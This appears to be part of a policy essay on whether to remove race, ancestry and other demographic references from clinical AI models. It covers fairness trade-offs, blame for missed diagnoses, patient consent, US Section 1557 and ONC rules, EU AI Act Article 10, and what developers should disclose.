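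Kinney (2025) observes that accuracy and fairness can conflict and that there are no obvious rules for trading one against the other. Levelling down is an easier case than most, because the loss of accuracy benefits no one. A defender of removal might answer that equal treatment has benefits that don't appear in such a table. If Black patients trusted a blinded model more and came to the clinic sooner, some of them would be better off, and the objection would no longer apply. This defense needs evidence that patients would behave that way.

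Removing group information sometimes benefits one group at another's expense instead of levelling down. Black patients gained in the simulation by Adam and colleagues, and White patients gained in the detection of recurrent bowel cancer. *Fairness as an afterthought* (Banja, Gichoya and colleagues, 2023) likewise warns that deleting an attribute to help one group may make predictions worse for another, and concludes that fairness through unawareness is "not always effective, possible, or even ethically warranted".

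### Withheld knowledge and prejudice

Suppose two women die of complications of undiagnosed sickle cell disease. One woman's doctor thought she was lying about her pain. The other's doctor relied on a model that had never learned who gets the disease, because its developer had deleted that information to prevent bias. The women suffered the same harm, but many people would say the first was wronged more.

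One reason is that the first doctor also insulted her by refusing to believe her. Miranda Fricker, whose work Puddifoot uses, calls this *testimonial injustice*: believing people less than they deserve because of a prejudice about their group. The developer had no such contempt and was trying to protect patients like the second woman.

But good intentions are a weaker excuse than they seem. Basu retells W. K. Clifford's story of a shipowner who has doubts about an old ship, talks himself out of them, and sincerely believes the ship is safe when it sails. Clifford holds him guilty of the passengers' deaths, and says he would have been just as guilty if they had arrived safely, because he had no right to his belief. A developer is in much the same position, and has less excuse than a doctor who trusted the model, if they know that some diagnoses depend on ancestry but delete the references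 and never measure how many diagnoses the model then misses.

The errors caused by removal also fall mostly on patients for whom the majority's base rates are wrong, often the same people who suffer from prejudice. Bolinger's point about repeated harm concerns beliefs, but it seems to apply here too, since a small risk is worse when it falls on the same group at every visit than when it is spread across everybody. Peña-Guzmán and Reynolds (2019) argue in *The Harm of Ableism* that research on medical error has paid too little attention to errors that come from bias against groups. Errors from missing knowledge could be even easier to overlook, because the model's answer would not look prejudiced.

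A developer can defend a policy that causes some errors if it prevents more or worse ones, much as a health service can defend a vaccine with rare side effects. The defence is stronger when the people who bear the risk also benefit. Prejudice has no such defence, so a prejudiced doctor may still deserve more blame than a careful developer. But the harm of a missed diagnosis should count the same whatever caused it, so a developer who hides the woman's ancestry to protect her from suspicion still has to explain how she will get her blood test.

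## Who should decide, and what does the law allow?

The woman in the emergency note can't ask the developer for that explanation. She probably doesn't know which model the hospital uses, and the hospital probably doesn't know which words the developer deleted. Where the removal takes place determines who makes that choice and who can reverse it.

| | Who decides | Whom it affects | How to reverse it |
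|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus scrubbing | The developer, before training | Every user of the model and of later models built on it | Retrain the model |
| Representation erasure | The developer, or a hospital that can edit the model | Every user of that version | Go back to the earlier version, if someone kept it |
| Input blinding | The hospital or its software supplier | Patients whose records pass through the filter | Turn off the filter, or restore a single fact |

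A company that removes demographic references from training data makes that choice for hospitals in many countries, whose views about race may differ. French law, for example, tightly restricts statistics on ethnicity, while American hospitals collect them routinely.

Scrubbing training data is also hard to detect from outside. A model that never learned an association answers as fluently as one that did, so the doctor sees a plausible list of diagnoses with one disease missing or ranked too low. But with input blinding, the doctor can open the original record and see what the filter removed.

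Leaving the decision to developers has an advantage for the many clinics that have nobody who could set up and check a filter. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) includes a separate approach for small hospitals and those that mostly treat poor patients. But a developer could help these clinics by supplying a filter that is on by default. Doctors could then restore a patient's ancestry for a question about anaemia and leave it hidden for a question about pain relief, and the hospital could log each change.

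### What patients can choose

Patients have little say over training data. Under US privacy rules, a hospital can share records without consent once it has removed 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, phone numbers and street addresses. The list doesn't include race, sex or ages below 90, so "de-identified" records usually keep their demographic references.

A right to opt out would change little for someone who dislikes what models learn about their group, because a model can learn it from everyone else's records. Individual consent also doesn't address harm to the group. In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai, a Native American people in Arizona, gave blood to university researchers for a study of diabetes. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's origins, and the tribe objected even though the donors had signed broadly worded consent forms. The university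 settled the case in 2010.

Consent works better with input blinding, because the hospital can ask at the time of treatment. A form could explain that ancestry helps doctors decide whom to test for certain inherited diseases, and let patients decline to state theirs. It should ask separately whether the hospital may use the answer to check its model for bias. Otherwise patients who decline because they distrust the model will also be left out of the audits that could show whether they are right. Age is harder to make optional, since a doctor can't safely choose a dose for a child of unknown age.

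The demographic label in a patient's record may also be wrong. Some hospitals ask patients to describe themselves, while at others a clerk guesses from a face or a name. Even rare mistakes matter for small groups. Suppose a group makes up 100 of a hospital's 10,000 patients, and a disease affects 10% of the group and 1% of everyone else. If staff label all 100 correctly but also give the label to 1% of the other 9,900 patients, 99 of the 199 labels are wrong. The disease rate among patients with the label is then about 5.5%, and a model that applies the group's true rate of 10% to all of them overestimates the risk for about half.

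Self-description avoids many of these mistakes and lets patients say who they are. But it isn't a measure of ancestry, since people may not know where their grandparents came from. Auditors may also need the label staff assigned, because a clerk's wrong guess is evidence of how they saw the patient.

Deleting the label altogether does the most harm to the smallest groups. In the same hospital, the disease affects 1.09% of all patients. A model that can't tell the groups apart will apply that rate to everyone, which is almost exactly right for the majority but about nine times too low for the small group. This supports the complaint that deletion erases people whom medical writing already neglects. If a textbook has one sentence about how a rash looks on dark skin, and a filter deletes the word "dark", the model may learn only how the rash looks on pale skin.

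On the other hand, much of the little text about a small group may be prejudiced, and its members may be glad to lose it. They can judge this better than a developer can. In KFF's *AI in Health Care* (2026), the emergency physician Uché Blackstock argues that the communities a tool is meant to serve should help shape its governance. *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias* likewise recommends involving patients and communities at every stage. According to Digital Health Insights, the civil rights organisation NAACP has proposed councils to record which populations the training data represents, and quarterly plain-language reports on how systems perform. A hospital can consult its own patients about a filter, but a developer with users worldwide would find it much harder to consult everyone affected.

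### The US rule on clinical tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the US health reform law of 2010, prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. Since 2024 the regulations under it have included a rule on "patient care decision support tools", section 92.210 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024). The term covers anything a hospital uses to support clinical decisions, from language models to the paper triage flowcharts mentioned in Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. Hospitals and other covered organisations have three duties:

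- They must not discriminate through their use of these tools.
- They must make reasonable, continuing efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
- They must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify.

Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* explains that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added the duties to identify tools and reduce risk partly because commenters described how hard it is to tell whether a tool has discriminatory features. Hospitals have had to comply with both duties since May 2025. A company that only sells models to hospitals generally has no duties under the rule.

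The rule neither requires removal nor bans the use of race. To reduce the risk of discrimination, a hospital may delete a race input, test the tool, adjust it or limit its use. The American Hospital Association asked for this kind of flexibility when HHS proposed the regulations, warning that beneficial algorithms should not be "over-deterred".

The wording may still encourage hospitals to remove demographic references. A hospital that does so could argue that its model no longer has an input that measures race, so it has nothing to identify and no specific risk to reduce. That would be a poor reason to stop checking, because the model can infer race from the rest of the note and the general ban on discrimination still applies.

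Removing demographic references could also expose a hospital to a complaint. If a model trained without them misses sickle cell disease more often than the model it replaced, Black patients will bear most of the harm. Because the model treats everyone alike, a complaint would have to rest on unequal effects. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, so HHS seems unlikely to pursue one at present.

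The duties still apply. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulations, but only where they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) that the other provisions "remain in force", and section 92.210 is among them. It is less certain how strictly HHS will enforce that section. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* noted shortly before the 2025 deadline that the department had reorganised and that several online compliance guides had disappeared.

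Meanwhile, hospitals are losing information that would help them comply. Since January 2025, suppliers of federally certified record software have had to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool they offer. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes these facts, which include the tool's intended patients, known risks, training data and performance. Suppliers also had to state whether the tool used race, ethnicity, sex or age as an input. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the disclosure to a nutrition label, and The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls it the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

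In October 2026 ONC, the federal office that certifies this software, issued a rule abolishing the requirement. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, puts the savings from the whole rule at $1.55 billion. Under ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), most of the changes take effect in late December and the rest on 1 January 2027. Suppliers will then no longer have to tell hospitals which tools use race, but hospitals will still have to look for them. They can instead make disclosure a condition of purchase, and Runquist provides sample contract clauses.

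### The European rule on data and bias

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination, and to take steps against those biases. High-risk systems include most AI that needs outside certification as a medical device, as well as systems for triaging emergency patients. The data must also be representative enough of the people on whom hospitals will use the system, and have statistical properties suited to them.

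A developer needs data on ethnicity to check for ethnic bias, but EU privacy law restricts the use of such data. The EU AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be good enough. They must also control access, keep the data from other parties, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the storage period ends. Age and sex don't count as sensitive data under EU privacy law, so developers don't need this exception to use them to check for bias.

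Article 10 neither requires nor forbids removing demographic references. Deleting a stereotype could be a reasonable step against bias, but heavy scrubbing could make the data less suitable for some of the patients hospitals will use the system on. The exception for sensitive data would also be pointless if nobody kept group labels. Developers must delete those labels after correcting a bias, which makes it harder to check later whether the bias has returned, as it can when the model or the patients change.

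The exception covers only work on bias. A European doctor who considers a patient's ethnicity in a diagnosis relies on a different provision of privacy law, which allows the use of sensitive data for medical care.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. It also proposed delaying the high-risk rules, which were due to apply to medical devices in August 2027. A developer who wants to rely on the exception should check the latest wording and dates.

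### When should a model keep race or ancestry?

Because neither law lists acceptable uses, hospitals need their own criteria. Runquist offers criteria for when to keep race or ancestry as a variable in a model, intended for hospital leaders who choose which tools to buy. *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* describes the trade-offs that any such criteria must address. Removing race can prevent race-based medicine, but removal alone can make a model less fair if race tracks health differences that the other inputs miss. Adding social or biological measurements can reduce the need for race, though inaccurate measurements add noise.

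These trade-offs and the evidence from clinical formulas suggest some questions to ask about each use. The table applies those questions to carbamazepine, which can cause a severe skin reaction, and to a model that recommends pain relief.

| Question | Warning about carbamazepine | Amount of pain relief |
|---|---|---|
| What does the label stand for? | A gene that is much more common in some Asian populations than in others | Nothing known that would justify giving one race less relief |
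| Can the hospital measure that directly? | Yes, but the result may not arrive before treatment has to start | The patient can describe the pain |
| Does the model predict the right thing? | Yes, a skin reaction | Not if it predicts what doctors used to prescribe |
| What if the model is wrong? | A needless blood test, or a reaction that can kill | Untreated pain, or too much of a dangerous drug |

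A hospital that doesn't genetically test every patient considered for carbamazepine has good reason to keep ancestry data. It should record something more specific than "Asian", preferably in the patient's own words, and use it only to recommend the genetic test. Once the result arrives, the model should rely on that instead of ancestry.

The model should not have access to a patient's race when it recommends pain relief. Codeine is a possible exception, because a gene affects how fast the body turns it into morphine, and variants of that gene are more common in some populations than in others. But people within every population also differ widely in which variants they carry, and a doctor who is worried about them can test the patient or choose another drug. The hospital should still keep race on file to check whether the model recommends less pain relief for some groups.

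For the patient in the emergency note, ancestry should affect whether she gets a test for sickle cell disease, but race should not affect how much pain relief she gets. A hospital that approves or bans the use of race for a whole model will get one of these decisions wrong. A filter applied to each question separately could get both right, but a model trained without demographic references would have no knowledge of ancestry to use in deciding on the test.

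Before adopting a rule like this, a hospital should compare the model's results with and without the label for each group of its own patients, because overall accuracy can mislead. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, the model with race had an AUC of 0.842, about the same as similar models from earlier research, but including race made it miss more of the Black and Hispanic patients who needed admission.

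### What a developer should disclose

A developer who scrubs a corpus should publish the list of terms and the words that replaced them. If a classifier chose what to delete, the developer should describe how it worked and estimate from a sample how many references it missed and how much other text it damaged. An invented disclosure might read:

> We replaced 312 terms for race, ethnicity, nationality and religion with "person" or "people". About 2% of these references remain. We did not change terms for age, sex or pregnancy. On 600 cases in which ancestry affects the diagnosis, this model's accuracy was 64%, compared with 81% for an unscrubbed model. On 600 cases in which ancestry is irrelevant, both models scored 83%. A separate table gives missed diagnoses and needless tests for each group. This model is not suitable for deciding whom to test for inherited diseases, estimating risk from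 ancestry, or checking drug warnings that depend on ancestry.

The two sets of cases need separate scores because an average would hide the damage. If only one case in a hundred depended on ancestry, a fall from 81% to 64% on those cases would lower the overall score by less than 0.2 points.

Results for each group should come with the number of cases. If a model misses nothing in n cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A model with a perfect score on 30 Native American patients could therefore still miss as many as one diagnosis in ten.

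*Gender and racial bias unveiled*, a review of clinical AI research, found that a substantial number of studies gave no demographic information about their patients, and that many models used private data that outsiders can't check. It recommends that funders and policymakers make standardised reporting a condition of funding.

The disclosure should also stay with the model. Another company may fine-tune a model trained on scrubbed data on ordinary hospital notes and sell it under a new name, and no one could tell from those notes what the original developer had deleted.
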